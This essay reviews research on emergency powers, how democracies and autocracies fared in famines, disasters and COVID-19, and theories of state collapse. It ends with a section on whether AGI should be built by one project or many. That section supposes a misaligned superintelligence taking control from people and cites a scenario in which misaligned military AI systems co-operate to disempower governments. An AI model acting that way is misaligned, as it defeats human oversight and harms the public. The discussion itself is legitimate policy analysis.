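Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of members and later ones need 60%, and courts can decide whether the emergency is valid. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed raising the required majority in steps until it reaches 80%. A government could then act immediately, but it would need more and more support to continue. However, just over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency while people were still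 in danger.

Requiring more approvals for a state of emergency does not always make government more lawful. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations (about 13%) unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies, but declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because governments in a hurry skipped that step.

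The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were more likely in democracies and in countries with a better rule of law. These results make it hard to assume that elected leaders will follow the rules when they are frightened, although a democracy may have more rules to break and an unlawful lockdown may still save lives.

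Schwab would have legislatures meet automatically when a governor declares an emergency, so that they could review individual orders without ending the whole response. He also suggests more reporting and some form of direct review by voters. Automatic meetings would deal with the absent legislators in his Kentucky example, but states would still need a rule for when legislators meet and cannot agree. Letting the powers lapse may cut off aid to tornado victims, while letting them continue allows a governor with enough allies to keep them after the towns have been rebuilt. A state could avoid some of this by letting aid continue automatically but requiring a new vote to extend curfews, censorship and other restrictions on rights.

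## How democracies and autocracies have come through famines, disasters and pandemics

Researchers have compared democracies and autocracies directly by counting how many people die under each when crops fail, rivers flood or a new virus arrives. Most of them call a country democratic if it has free elections and a free press, so their results mainly concern the power to criticise and remove leaders. They are less informative about how many people take part in a decision, since an elected president may decide alone and a dictatorship may decide by committee.

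### Famines

The economist Amartya Sen (1999) wrote in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He mainly compares India with China, where he puts deaths in the Great Leap famine at nearly 30 million. China was in many ways doing better economically than India, but India's last great famine was in 1943, under British rule. Sen notes that famines stopped once India had elections and a free press.

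Sen gives two reasons why democracies avoid famine. Newspapers and opposition parties report hunger early, so the government knows about it. Elections then give the government a reason to act, because rulers don't starve in a famine and lose nothing by it unless voters can remove them. Sen thinks acting is usually cheap, because people starve when they can't pay for food, even if the country has enough. A government can hire them to build roads, and they can buy food with their wages.

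In the early 1980s, food production fell by 38% in Zimbabwe and 17% in Botswana, but neither country had a famine. Sudan and Ethiopia did have famines, though their food production fell by only 11% and 12%. In 1984, however, Zimbabwe's army deliberately kept food from people in part of drought-stricken Matabeleland.

Elections don't fully explain this pattern. A famine usually threatens less than 10% of the population, so a government could lose every victim's vote and still win. Sen's answer, in a 2008 lecture to the Indian parliament, was that newspapers and public debate make many other people angry on the victims' behalf, which depends on voters caring about strangers.

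Democratic governments may sometimes not care enough to prevent famine deaths. In 1966 and 1967, drought ruined harvests in the Indian state of Bihar, which had about 50 million people. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) reports that official records imply about 50,000 extra deaths in the first year and 175,000 in the second, though demographers distrust the records. The state government would not declare a famine before an election. The national government at first refused to help because it thought the state's leaders were incompetent, although the same party led both governments. Most of the grain that finally arrived came from the United States.

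Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, argues that Bihar had a famine by Sen's own definition and that India's free press did not report it reliably. The highest estimate of deaths in Bihar is still less than a hundredth of Sen's figure for China, so the case is stronger evidence against his claim that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy than against his comparison of India with China.

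Other disputed cases include Malawi in 2002, Niger in 2005 and Sudan in 1988. Sudan had an elected government when about 250,000 people died there, many of them in the south, where the government was fighting a civil war. Sen's defenders can reply that a country is not a working democracy if its government starves part of the population. That is reasonable up to a point, but no famine could refute Sen's claim if a country stops counting as a democracy whenever it lets people starve.

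Plümper and Neumayer explain such cases by the cost of relief. Feeding the hungry means higher taxes or food prices for everyone else, so an elected government may lose more support by acting than by doing nothing. A dictator can compensate the few important supporters who are affected and ignore the rest. Food aid from abroad removes most of the cost, and Plümper and Neumayer expected democracies to pass more of the aid on to the people who need it.

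They tested this using data from 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000, which include 35 deadly famines. The nine famines in democracies killed an average of about 43,000 people, compared with an average of about 82,000 for the 26 in autocracies.

These averages depend heavily on the Bangladesh famine of 1974, which accounts for 1.5 million of the roughly 2.1 million deaths in autocracies. Without it, the autocracies' average falls to about 25,000. Bangladesh had elected a parliament in 1973, so one could reasonably count it as a democracy, and the democracies' average would then be nearly 190,000. On the other hand, the data leave out North Korea's famine of the 1990s, which probably killed at least several hundred thousand people.

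The full statistical analysis is more informative because it accounts for income, civil war and population. It found that more democratic countries had fewer famine deaths and that food aid saved more lives in democracies. In data for 102 poorer countries up to 2006, democracy was also associated with fewer deaths. Low corruption and effective government were associated with fewer deaths in both democracies and autocracies. However, the political scientist Olivier Rubin measured famine differently and found no systematic link with democracy.

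Democracies do much less well against hunger that is too common to make the news. Sen told the Indian parliament that India's democracy had been far less effective against chronic undernourishment, especially among children, than against famine. Burchi and Tridico, in *Institutions, Famine and Inequality*, find that democracy prevents famine but makes no significant difference to income inequality.

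In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates in India and China. India's was 12 per thousand people a year and China's was 7, a difference of about 3.9 million extra deaths in India each year. At that rate, India had as many extra deaths every eight years as China had in its famine. China's one-party government had spread basic health care widely without waiting for anyone to demand it.

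Democracy seems to work best against sudden, visible suffering that people can blame on somebody. A danger that grows slowly, such as bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics, may get as little attention as malnutrition.

### Earthquakes, storms and floods

Governments can reduce deaths from natural disasters by enforcing building codes and issuing warnings. In a 2005 paper, the economist Matthew Kahn compared deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. He estimated that if income per person in a country of 100 million rose from $2,000 to $14,000, about 760 fewer people would die in disasters each year. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

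Democracies tend to be better run as well as richer. Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016), in *Gimme Shelter*, tried to separate the effect of democracy from that of good administration. They scored 125 countries from 0 to 10 on each, and counted how many people an average disaster left in need of urgent help. Before any adjustments, each extra point of democracy was associated with about 36% fewer people affected. After adjusting for income, population, the number of disasters and the quality of administration, the figure fell to about 13% and was only marginally significant.

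The effect of democracy turned out to depend on the administration. In their final model, an extra point of democracy changes the logarithm of the number of people affected by

0.471 − 0.106q

where q is the quality of administration. The sign changes at a q of about 4.4. In a well-run country with a q of 8, an extra point of democracy goes with 31% fewer people affected. In a badly run country with a q of 2, it goes with 30% more.

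Elected politicians in badly run states may build shelters for their supporters but lack officials capable of protecting anyone else. But badly run autocracies may fail to count their victims, which would make them look safer than they are. Countries that became more democratic during the study showed no clear improvement, perhaps because they still relied on roads and flood defences built under earlier governments.

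If democracy does save lives, fear of losing office is a likely reason. In *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* (2012), Quiroz Flores and Smith studied 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004 and estimated that 10,000 disaster deaths in a year nearly double a democratic leader's risk of losing power but hardly change an autocrat's.

Five disasters in a year raised an autocrat's risk of losing office by about 20% even if nobody died, but lowered a democratic leader's by about 7%. Quiroz Flores and Smith think this is because disasters bring angry survivors together, which makes protest easier to organise. An autocrat may therefore have more reason to disperse survivors than to save them. Within a week of Cyclone Nargis striking Burma in 2008, the army began forcing survivors out of camps, schools and monasteries.

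Some autocrats do prepare. The political scientist Jennifer Bussell argues that ruling elites take disasters seriously when earlier ones have hurt many people and a strong opposition could exploit the next. How well they prepare then depends on the state's capacity. *Government repression and the death toll from natural disasters* reports fewer deaths in both the least and the most repressive countries. It suggests this is because governments known for abusing human rights expect little foreign help and so invest more in protecting themselves.

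Cuba fits that explanation well. It is a one-party state on bad terms with its richest neighbour, and it evacuates people early, street by street. Oxfam America counted 665 deaths in all the countries hit by six major hurricanes between 1996 and 2002, of which 16 were in Cuba.

*Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* (Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent study, covering 2,225 floods between 2000 and 2018. The researchers used satellite maps to estimate how many people each flood had reached. They fitted their models to the floods up to 2014 and tested how well these predicted deaths in later ones. Recent armed conflict was the best predictor overall, and government effectiveness predicted deaths about as well for the later floods. Countries whose governments answered to their citizens also lost fewer people. Including all social groups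 in political life mattered less, though the differences among the measures other than conflict were small and uncertain.

In *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* (2025), the same researchers estimate that average flood deaths would fall by nearly half if every country had New Zealand's political conditions. Those conditions include peace and competence as well as democracy, so democracy alone would presumably achieve less. Peace may account for much of the reduction. Storm Daniel killed more than 10,000 people in Libya in 2023, when two dams failed that officials had neglected during years of civil war. Hobbes would have seen this as an argument for a strong sovereign, because he thought peace depended on one.

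Vesco and colleagues also credit Bangladesh's "capable and accountable institutions" for the evacuation of more than two million people before Cyclone Amphan in 2020. Those institutions were certainly capable by then, but V-Dem, a research project that rates the world's governments, classed Bangladesh as an autocracy that year because its elections were no longer free and fair.

### COVID-19

Democracies appeared to do worse than autocracies in early counts of Covid-19 deaths. Gabriel Cepaluni, Michael Dorsch and Réka Branyiczki found that more democratic countries had more reported deaths per person during the first 100 days, and had them sooner. In *Curse of Democracy* (2021), Yusuke Narita and Ayumi Sudo argued that democracy caused more deaths and slower economic growth in 2020.

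A death enters the official count only if somebody tests the patient, a doctor names the virus on the death certificate and the government publishes the total. Excess deaths are harder to hide. Researchers calculate them by counting all deaths in a period, whatever the cause, and subtracting the number expected from earlier years. If 100,000 people normally die in a country each year and 115,000 die in a pandemic year, there are 15,000 excess deaths, even if the government reports only 3,000 deaths from the virus. The figure also includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it falls if a lockdown prevents deaths from flu or traffic accidents.

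WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, compared with 5.4 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak, who collected death records from around the world, found that Tajikistan had understated its COVID-19 deaths by a factor of about 100. Democracies undercounted too. India reported about 480,000 deaths, while WHO estimated 4.7 million, a figure the Indian government rejected.

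The comparison between regimes changed once researchers used these figures. In 2022, Neumayer and Plümper found that the gap between excess and official deaths was larger in more autocratic countries. The same year, Vageesh Jain and colleagues compared 78 countries and found lower excess mortality in the more democratic ones. Carl Henrik Knutsen and Palina Kolvani, in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (2024), concluded that much of autocracies' apparent advantage came from their statistics.

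These studies don't prove that democracies did better everywhere. Many poor autocracies have no complete register of deaths, so researchers must leave them out or estimate their deaths with models. Death rates also varied widely among democracies. According to WHO, excess deaths were above 400 a year per 100,000 people in Peru and Bulgaria and about 140 in the United States, while Japan, Australia and New Zealand had fewer deaths than usual. Russia's rate, about 370, was much higher than that of most democracies but lower than Peru's.

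Age explains a good deal of this, because the virus was far more dangerous to old people. In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found that age accounted for about 47% of the variation in how likely an infected person was to die, and income per person for about 3%.

Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and, above all, one another. The study estimated that there would have been 40% fewer infections if people everywhere had trusted one another at least as much as Danes do, and 13% fewer if they had trusted their governments at least as much as Danes trust theirs. These figures assume that trust caused the lower infection rates, but people may trust one another more in countries that are already well run. Surveys also measure trust poorly in dictatorships, where people may be afraid to say they distrust the government.

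The strongest case for central control is China's response to Covid-19. Officials in Wuhan delayed during the first weeks, but once national leaders acted, they stopped the virus in a country of 1.4 billion people and kept it rare for almost two years. WHO estimated that deaths in China in 2020 and 2021 were about normal. If people had died at the American rate, China would have had about 4 million more deaths. Life was fairly ordinary in most Chinese cities for much of that time, and the economy grew in 2020 while nearly every other large economy shrank. Vietnam, another one-party state, reported only 35 deaths in 2020 among nearly 100 million people.

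Taiwan and New Zealand, which have elected governments, also contained the virus, so containment did not require a dictator. But both are islands, so their borders are much easier to close. China and Vietnam have long land borders, and no large democracy on a continent contained the virus as well as they did.

China found it much harder to end its COVID restrictions. In the spring of 2022, the government confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. It had not approved the foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens, and many of the oldest people had not had a booster. In late November, a fire in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for slowing the rescue. Protests spread to several cities. Within two weeks, at the start of winter, the government abandoned most of its restrictions.

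China's government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the five weeks after it ended its zero-COVID policy. Hong Xiao and colleagues used obituaries from Chinese universities to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths in December 2022 and January 2023, though the true number could plausibly be less than half or more than twice that. New Zealand vaccinated more than 90% of its adults before it let the virus spread, and avoided a disaster of this kind. China's leaders had nearly three years to prepare, and citizens could not vote them out for failing to do so.

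Even so, Xiao's estimate comes to about 130 deaths per 100,000 people, less than half the US death rate for 2020 and 2021 alone. China's record is therefore better than that of many democracies, although a planned exit could have saved a large share of those who died.

### From disasters to global catastrophes

Researchers cannot assign countries to democracy or dictatorship at random, and democracies tend to be richer, more peaceful and better run in the first place. These differences are hard to adjust for. If wealth makes countries democratic, researchers who ignore income will credit democracy with lives saved by wealth. But adjusting for income will hide part of democracy's benefit if democracy makes countries richer.

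Comparing each country with itself over time avoids some of these problems, but the results conflict. Ahlbom and Povitkina found no clear effect with this method. Quiroz Flores and Smith found fewer disaster deaths in democracies when they compared different countries, but no significant difference within countries. Vesco and colleagues, who studied floods, still found that political conditions mattered.

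The evidence that capable administration saves lives is more consistent, and both democracies and autocracies can have it. In a badly run dictatorship, training officials and enforcing building codes might save more lives in the next earthquake than holding an election would. Over a longer period, though, newspapers and opposition parties help keep officials honest.

All these events were also small by the standards of global catastrophe. COVID-19 killed about one person in 500 in its first two years. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would be about 50 times as deadly, and it would remove the foreign help that both kinds of government have relied on. American grain fed the hungry in Bihar, but after a nuclear war that ruined harvests across the northern hemisphere, few countries would have grain to spare, and elected governments would be under strong pressure to keep it for their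 own voters.

Elections may also do little to prepare a country for a disaster that has never happened. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although they estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. A democratic leader can therefore lose office over deaths but gains little by preventing them. A dictator who expects to rule for 30 years has more reason to invest in protection that may not be needed for decades, but nobody can vote him out if he neglects it.

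## Do unequal and top-down societies collapse sooner?

A government can survive one flood or famine and still grow weaker over time. To find out whether top-down rule weakens societies over centuries, researchers have to study states that have already ended. Kemp does this in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) and argues that inequality in wealth and power weakens a society until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

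### How a Goliath forms

Kemp calls a society a "Goliath" if a few people dominate the rest by controlling resources, decisions, weapons and information. The name comes from the giant warrior in the Bible. The term covers modern countries as well as ancient empires. In Open Forum's *Goliath's curse*, the palaeontologist John Long notes that even Norway and Australia count.

In Kemp's account, people lived in small, fairly equal bands for most of the past 300,000 years and could walk away from anyone who tried to rule them. He thinks three conditions ended this, and he calls them "Goliath fuel":

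- **Lootable resources.** Grain ripens in plain view at a known time and keeps well, so an armed group can seize it and store it.
- **Weapons that a few people can monopolise.** Anyone can sharpen a wooden spear, but a bronze sword takes scarce metal and skill to make.
- **"Caged" land.** Farmers surrounded by desert, sea or mountains have nowhere to go, and leaving would mean abandoning their fields.

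According to *Cursed by inequality* (2025), the Fairness Foundation's summary of a London event, Kemp said that unequal states arose independently in only four regions: the Near East, China, Mesoamerica and the Andes. People in all four grew crops that could be stored and stolen. In Papua New Guinea, farmers grew taro and bananas, which are hard to store or tax, and no comparable elites formed. This fits Kemp's theory, but four regions are too few to rule out other explanations. In *‘Goliath's Curse’*, Otchere (2026) calls Kemp's views on how states emerged debatable.

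### How inequality might destroy a society

Once a few families are rich, they can buy influence and use it to get richer. Kemp thinks other problems follow. Officials become corrupt, and rich people compete for a limited number of top positions, sometimes by leading rebellions. Rulers conquer more land than they can defend, or exhaust the land they have. Ordinary people get poorer and have less reason to support the state. Eventually a drought or an invasion destroys the weakened state.

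Rome is one of his main examples. For centuries, conquest brought in enough plunder to keep taxes low despite corruption. Later, Rome's remaining neighbours were either too poor to be worth conquering or too strong to beat. The elite kept getting richer, but now at the expense of everyone else, and the weakened state could not keep invaders out.

Kemp also cites a review of 28 premodern states, which on average reached 77% of the maximum possible inequality. Inequality is at its maximum when a tiny elite takes everything except what other people need to survive. For example, if a country produces twice what its people need to survive, the elite can take at most half of its output, and at 77% of the maximum it would take about 38%.

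These figures show that premodern states were very unequal, but not that inequality destroyed them. If nearly all states were this unequal, inequality can't easily explain why some lasted 50 years and others 500.

The timing of inequality and collapse is also hard to interpret. Kemp follows the historian Walter Scheidel, who argues that inequality tends to rise until a war, revolution, plague or collapse reduces it. If Scheidel is right, inequality will be high before most collapses whether or not it caused them. A better test would compare states of the same age with different levels of inequality.

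Inequality may even help some states survive. Kemp accepts that rulers who take less from their people often have smaller armies, so a harsher neighbour may conquer them.

### What counts as the end of a state?

Much of Kemp's evidence comes from a database he built with Oscar Rousham. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes it as the largest collection of state lifespans. It gives start and end dates for more than 440 states between 3100 BCE and 2021. He defines a state as a set of central institutions that forcibly extract resources from the people of a territory and impose rules on them.

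States lasted 326 years on average, according to Long's review. Kemp's average for "mega-empires" was 155 years, according to Stephen Riggins's review (*Goliath’s Curse*, Peace Magazine, 2026).

However, a state in the database may have ended without collapsing. In the book, Kemp defines collapse as the break-up of a society's systems of power, with losses in hierarchy, population density and the energy people capture. The database also counts a state as ended when a coup replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, or when its political form changed, as Rome's did from republic to empire. Some of these changes might hardly have affected ordinary farmers. Kemp acknowledges the problem, has marked some of the dynastic changes, and hopes to separate real collapses from changes of ruler in a later version.

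He and Rousham also left out 30 societies because their dates were too uncertain or because it was unclear whether they were states. These include the Maya, Minoan Crete and Easter Island, some of the most famous cases in books about collapse. Also left out were the Indus Valley civilisation, where archaeologists have found little sign of kings, and the republics of Venice and Pisa. Leaving out doubtful cases is reasonable, but it may have removed some of the societies that shared power most widely. The database also has no measure of inequality, so it can't show by itself whether unequal states ended sooner.

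Some archaeologists object that the idea of a state projects modern politics onto ancient societies. Kemp replies that this criticism is usually aimed at Max Weber's definition of a state as a monopoly on violence, and that his own definition is broad enough to cover both the pharaohs' Egypt and the modern United States.

### Do states become weaker with age?

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, including Kemp, asked whether old states are more fragile than young ones. They analysed 324 premodern states from Kemp's database and, according to an article on the website Resilience, compared the results with those for 291 states from Seshat, a separate historical database.

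They used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study the risk of death. For each age, it divides the number of states that ended at that age by the number that had lasted that long. If 100 states reach the age of 50 and one ends within a year, for example, the yearly risk at that age is 1%. An earlier study of 42 empires by Samuel Arbesman found that this risk stayed constant, so a 200-year-old empire was as likely to end within a year as a 20-year-old one.

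Scheffer and colleagues found that a society's risk of collapse rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern was similar in Europe, China and the early civilisations of the Americas, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). In the same article, Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, said that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on what is happening inside a society.

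Gaps in the records could explain part of the rise. If many states that lasted only ten or twenty years are missing, young states will look safer than they were. But that would not easily explain why the risk kept rising into a state's second century.

The levelling off could also hide the continued weakening of surviving states, because the loss of the most fragile states lowers the average risk. Suppose half of all states have a 1% chance of ending each year and half have a 0.2% chance. The average risk starts at 0.6%, but after 200 years most of the fragile states have gone and it has fallen to about 0.33%, although no state has become safer.

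The study provides fairly good evidence that states become more vulnerable during their first two centuries, but much less evidence about why. The team lists growing inequality as a possible cause, along with environmental damage, increasing complexity and institutions that extract wealth. All four could build up over 200 years, and the team did not test them against one another.

Some very top-down states also lasted a long time. The Byzantine Empire survived for about a thousand years and the Ghana Empire in West Africa for about 900. Kemp argues that a shared religion and a willingness to reform and decentralise can offset the effects of inequality, as they did in Byzantium. This is plausible, but a historian can find some offsetting strength in almost any empire that survived. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure these strengths without knowing how long each state lasted.

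### Participation and ancient climate disasters

The archaeologist Peter Peregrine has tested more directly whether sharing power helps. In *Social Resilience to Climate-Related Disasters in Ancient Societies* (2018), he compared 33 societies before and after 22 climate disasters. He tested one theory that societies cope better when more people take part in decisions, and another that they cope better when they enforce strict social norms. His results supported the first theory.

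Peregrine later studied 20 societies that lived through one of the worst cold periods of the past 2,000 years. Large volcanic eruptions in 536, 540 and 547 blocked sunlight and cooled the northern hemisphere by one or two degrees. Some societies fell apart, while others flourished.

Most of these societies left no records of who voted or spoke at meetings, so Peregrine used physical traces of how leaders behaved. Maya kings, for example, had their names and portraits carved on monuments, whereas archaeologists can't identify a single ruler of Teotihuacan, a huge city in Mexico from roughly the same period. Leaders who shared power also tended to hold communal feasts and to live more like everyone else. Peregrine scored each society on five such features, including how freely its people dealt with outsiders, and averaged the scores.

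To measure resilience, he scored how much each society changed after 536 in six respects: population, health and famine, conflict, village organisation, regional organisation and communal ritual. Societies whose leaders kept power to themselves tended to change more. The correlation was 0.465, so differences in participation account for about 22% of the variation in overall change. A correlation this strong in the predicted direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

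That is a moderate result from a small sample. Of the six measures, only conflict was clearly related to participation before Peregrine adjusted for the number of levels of government. After the adjustment, that link disappeared, but the links with four other measures became significant. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than any claim about which part of society participation protects. Peregrine also tried to compare the 20 or so years before and after 536, but he could date some of the evidence only to within a century, so a few of the changes may have had other causes.

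Peregrine also counts a society as resilient if it stayed much the same, so if a drought led slaves to overthrow their masters, that would count as a failure to cope. *The Social Burden of Resilience* (2018) makes the related point that some people often bear the burden of keeping a system going for others.

### Why well-governed states may fall harder

Blanton, Feinman and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Collapse and State Failure*, scored 30 premodern states on how well they governed. The scores depended on whether a state provided public goods such as roads and granaries, whether it heard complaints and punished corrupt officials, and whether its rulers accepted limits on their power. A state could score well without elections.

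Governments were much better where rulers depended mainly on taxes and labour from ordinary people than where rulers had their own sources of wealth. The more authoritarian states also had more tax revolts, factional violence and fights over the succession. But these states lasted almost as long as the better-governed ones, 152 years on average compared with 166. With only 30 cases, the 14-year difference could easily be chance.

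This fits poorly with Kemp's claim to students at Stanford that democracy makes societies more durable, reported in Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse*. Well-governed states also tended to suffer more when they fell. Most of them went through a "major" decline, with widespread losses of population, farming and trade, while most authoritarian states had only a minor one. The comparison covers 19 states, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

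Blanton and colleagues suggest two reasons why collapse hurt people more under good governments. These governments built roads and markets that tied distant regions together, so those regions suffered when the connections broke. They also relied on taxpayers' trust. If the ruler stopped doing his part, people became less willing to pay, and they lost the granaries, flood defences and police they had come to depend on. People under a harsh ruler had never received much from the state, so they had less to lose.

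In Rome, Commodus became emperor in 180, during military and financial trouble, but was more interested in fighting as a gladiator than in governing. After his murder, Rome entered more than a century of crisis. Fifty-one people claimed to be emperor between 235 and 260. In India, the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb abandoned his predecessors' religious tolerance and taxed Hindus more than Muslims, which led to revolts. In China, later Ming emperors neglected their duties, and one used his eunuchs to extract money illegally.

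I think these cases are better evidence against concentrated authority than against good government. All three empires depended on the character of one man whom nobody could lawfully remove. Venice could impeach its chief officer, the doge, and did so several times. It kept to its principles until about 1600, longer than the three empires did. In the 1620s, its powerful Council of Ten did little when the family of the doge Giovanni Corner broke the law, and the council soon received even more power. Impeachment evidently helped for centuries, but it could not protect Venice when officials declined to use it.

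Four examples can't settle the matter, especially since Blanton and colleagues chose cases where bad leadership seemed to be the main cause of decline. A simpler explanation may be that well-governed states tended to have large and growing populations, so they had further to fall. Even after the decline, their people may have been no worse off than the subjects of a surviving autocracy.

### Who suffers in a collapse?

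Kemp thinks historians exaggerate the harm that past collapses did, because most written records come from palaces and temples. He calls this the "1% view of history". The *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, an ancient Egyptian text, laments a time when servants spoke freely and nobles grieved, but the servants may well have welcomed the change. When a state collapsed, many peasants no longer had to pay its taxes.

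But the same gap in the records makes it hard to know what the peasants thought. Riggins notes that by Kemp's own account, 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record. Skeletons help a little. People in much of the former Roman Empire seem to have grown taller after it fell, which could mean that they ate better without it. But Willem Jongman and colleagues reported in 2019 that diets had improved under Roman rule even as heights fell, and they blamed the shorter heights on diseases that spread through denser populations and trade. When a London audience member asked whether he idealised the past, Kemp conceded that not all collapses were liberating and that Britain experienced Rome's fall very differently from other parts of Europe.

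His claim that collapse makes societies more equal is also partly true by definition, since his definition of collapse includes a loss of hierarchy. People may become more equal after a collapse because the poor are freer or because everyone is now poor.

Kemp has stronger evidence that the rise of a Goliath can be bloody. Long describes a study of 3,539 skeletons from the ancient Near East in which violent injuries increased as cities grew. In the central Andes, however, *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years* (2025) reports that state rule had only a weak effect on violence compared with climate and population. That result doesn't fit well with either Kemp's view that states bring violence or Hobbes's view that they bring peace.

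Other researchers worry about which cases get studied. *Navigating polycrisis* (2023) argues that work on past environmental crises focuses repeatedly on a few well-known collapses. According to Resilience, a 2021 review found that 77% of studies of climate and past societies emphasised catastrophe and only 10% emphasised resilience. A historian who studies only collapses will find plenty of inequality, but can't tell how many societies that were just as unequal survived similar droughts.

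Even Easter Island, one of the best-known examples of a society destroying itself, is disputed. In *Collapse* (2005), Jared Diamond argued that the islanders ruined themselves by cutting down their trees. Kemp instead blames the slave raids and diseases that outsiders brought in the 1860s.

### Would a modern collapse be different?

Kemp does not expect people to benefit from the next collapse. He dates the change to about 1950, when nuclear weapons and global trade began to allow a local failure to spread worldwide. Ancient farmers could often leave a failing state and still grow their own food. Most people today depend on electricity, fertiliser and distant suppliers, and have nowhere outside the system to go. He thinks a modern collapse would be more like the fall of Denmark than that of Somalia, because most people would lose a state that keeps them healthy and safe.

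According to Riggins, Kemp puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at between 20% and 50%. That estimate is a judgement and could not be calculated from a count of ancient dynasties. Riggins also objects that Kemp calls the modern world "simply an intensification of the past" but contradicts this elsewhere. The two ideas are compatible if the causes of collapse are the same as before and only the consequences are worse, but then we can learn little about those consequences from past collapses.

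The lesson about connections may apply best today. Blanton and colleagues suspect that states collapsed more severely when their regions depended on one another, as regions all over the world now do. When floods hit Thailand in 2011, factories on several continents closed because they ran out of parts. But connections can also help, because neighbours and international lenders now often rescue failing states, which Bronze Age kings could rarely expect.

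Peregrine's results may apply to a small nuclear war. Climate models suggest that about 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could cool the world by around one degree, similar to the cold period after 536. He concludes that governments should involve local people in planning for disasters, which is sensible and cheap. But a war between the United States and Russia could cause several times as much cooling, and none of the societies he studied had to feed a city of ten million people.

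These studies are also about vulnerability, and provide little evidence about where the danger comes from. A pharaoh could not endanger people across the world, however unequal Egypt was. Kemp therefore needs modern evidence for his claim that a few powerful organisations, his "agents of doom", create today's worst hazards, and for his confidence in the democratic remedies he proposes.

A very unequal state today might last much longer than 326 years if it could completely prevent people from rebelling or leaving. People once limited how long an oppressive ruler could last by doing one or the other, but both are harder against a government with modern weapons, border controls and surveillance. However, Scheffer thinks modern societies are not immune to the forces that ended earlier states, according to the University of Exeter.

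## Should advanced AI be in one set of hands or many?

A government that wants to stop its citizens from rebelling or leaving still needs people to watch the cameras and guard the borders. AI could do that work, which would help a bad ruler stay in power. But AI might also create dangers that only a strong authority could control, so the arguments for and against central power both apply to it.

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do almost any intellectual work as well as a person. Superintelligence would do it much better than anyone. A superintelligent system would be misaligned if it pursued goals its developers did not intend, and it might then take control from people altogether. An aligned system would do what the people in charge of it wanted, so the danger would come from those people.

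### The case for a single project

If invention is like drawing balls from Bostrom's urn, each company that builds AGI makes another draw. If four companies each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of their system, the chance that at least one does is 19%, compared with 5% for a single project. Competition could raise the risk further, because a company that stops for six months of safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't.

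A single project might also be easier to protect from theft. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. With four companies, a spy needs to get past only the weakest of four security systems. One order could also stop a single project if tests showed something alarming, whereas four companies would each want to be sure that the other three had stopped too.

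Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, examined these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and found them weaker than they first appear. Regulators could limit racing among several companies. Rivals also have reasons to inspect one another's systems and publish safety research, such as wanting to look more responsible.

A Western project would still be racing with China. If the United States pooled its AI chips, it might get far enough ahead to pause before building a superintelligence. But China might pool its own chips in response, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A president who had justified the project as the way to beat China would also find it hard to pause it.

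The security argument has a similar weakness. A merged project would be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more valuable target, and spies might target it sooner. Forethought thinks a merger would protect the weights better from criminals and small groups than from China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying.

The companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems' mistakes may not be independent, and the 19% figure may be too high. One system also couldn't protect people from another if both had the same flaw. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) suggests that if the systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both misaligned, they might co-operate to disempower both governments.

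A merger therefore helps only if the single project is careful. If it rushed to beat China and had a 20% chance of losing control, it would be more dangerous than the four companies together.

### A single prize to seize

Forethought's best guess is that merging the Western AI projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A merged project would have no competitors, so fewer outsiders would know enough to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else with weaker AI. And it would be closer to the government, since a president can supervise one project more closely than six.

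A law could require the project to let other companies adapt and sell its models, and could forbid it to lobby politicians. But a company with competitors has to sell its products to stay in business, whereas a monopoly would sell them only while the government enforced the law. Forethought has seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough to stop the project from ignoring such limits once it had enormous power.

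The paper calls the overall answer "very unclear" and puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%. Someone who put that chance at 50%, and thought a merger would cut it to 40%, could accept all its claims about dictators and still want the merger.

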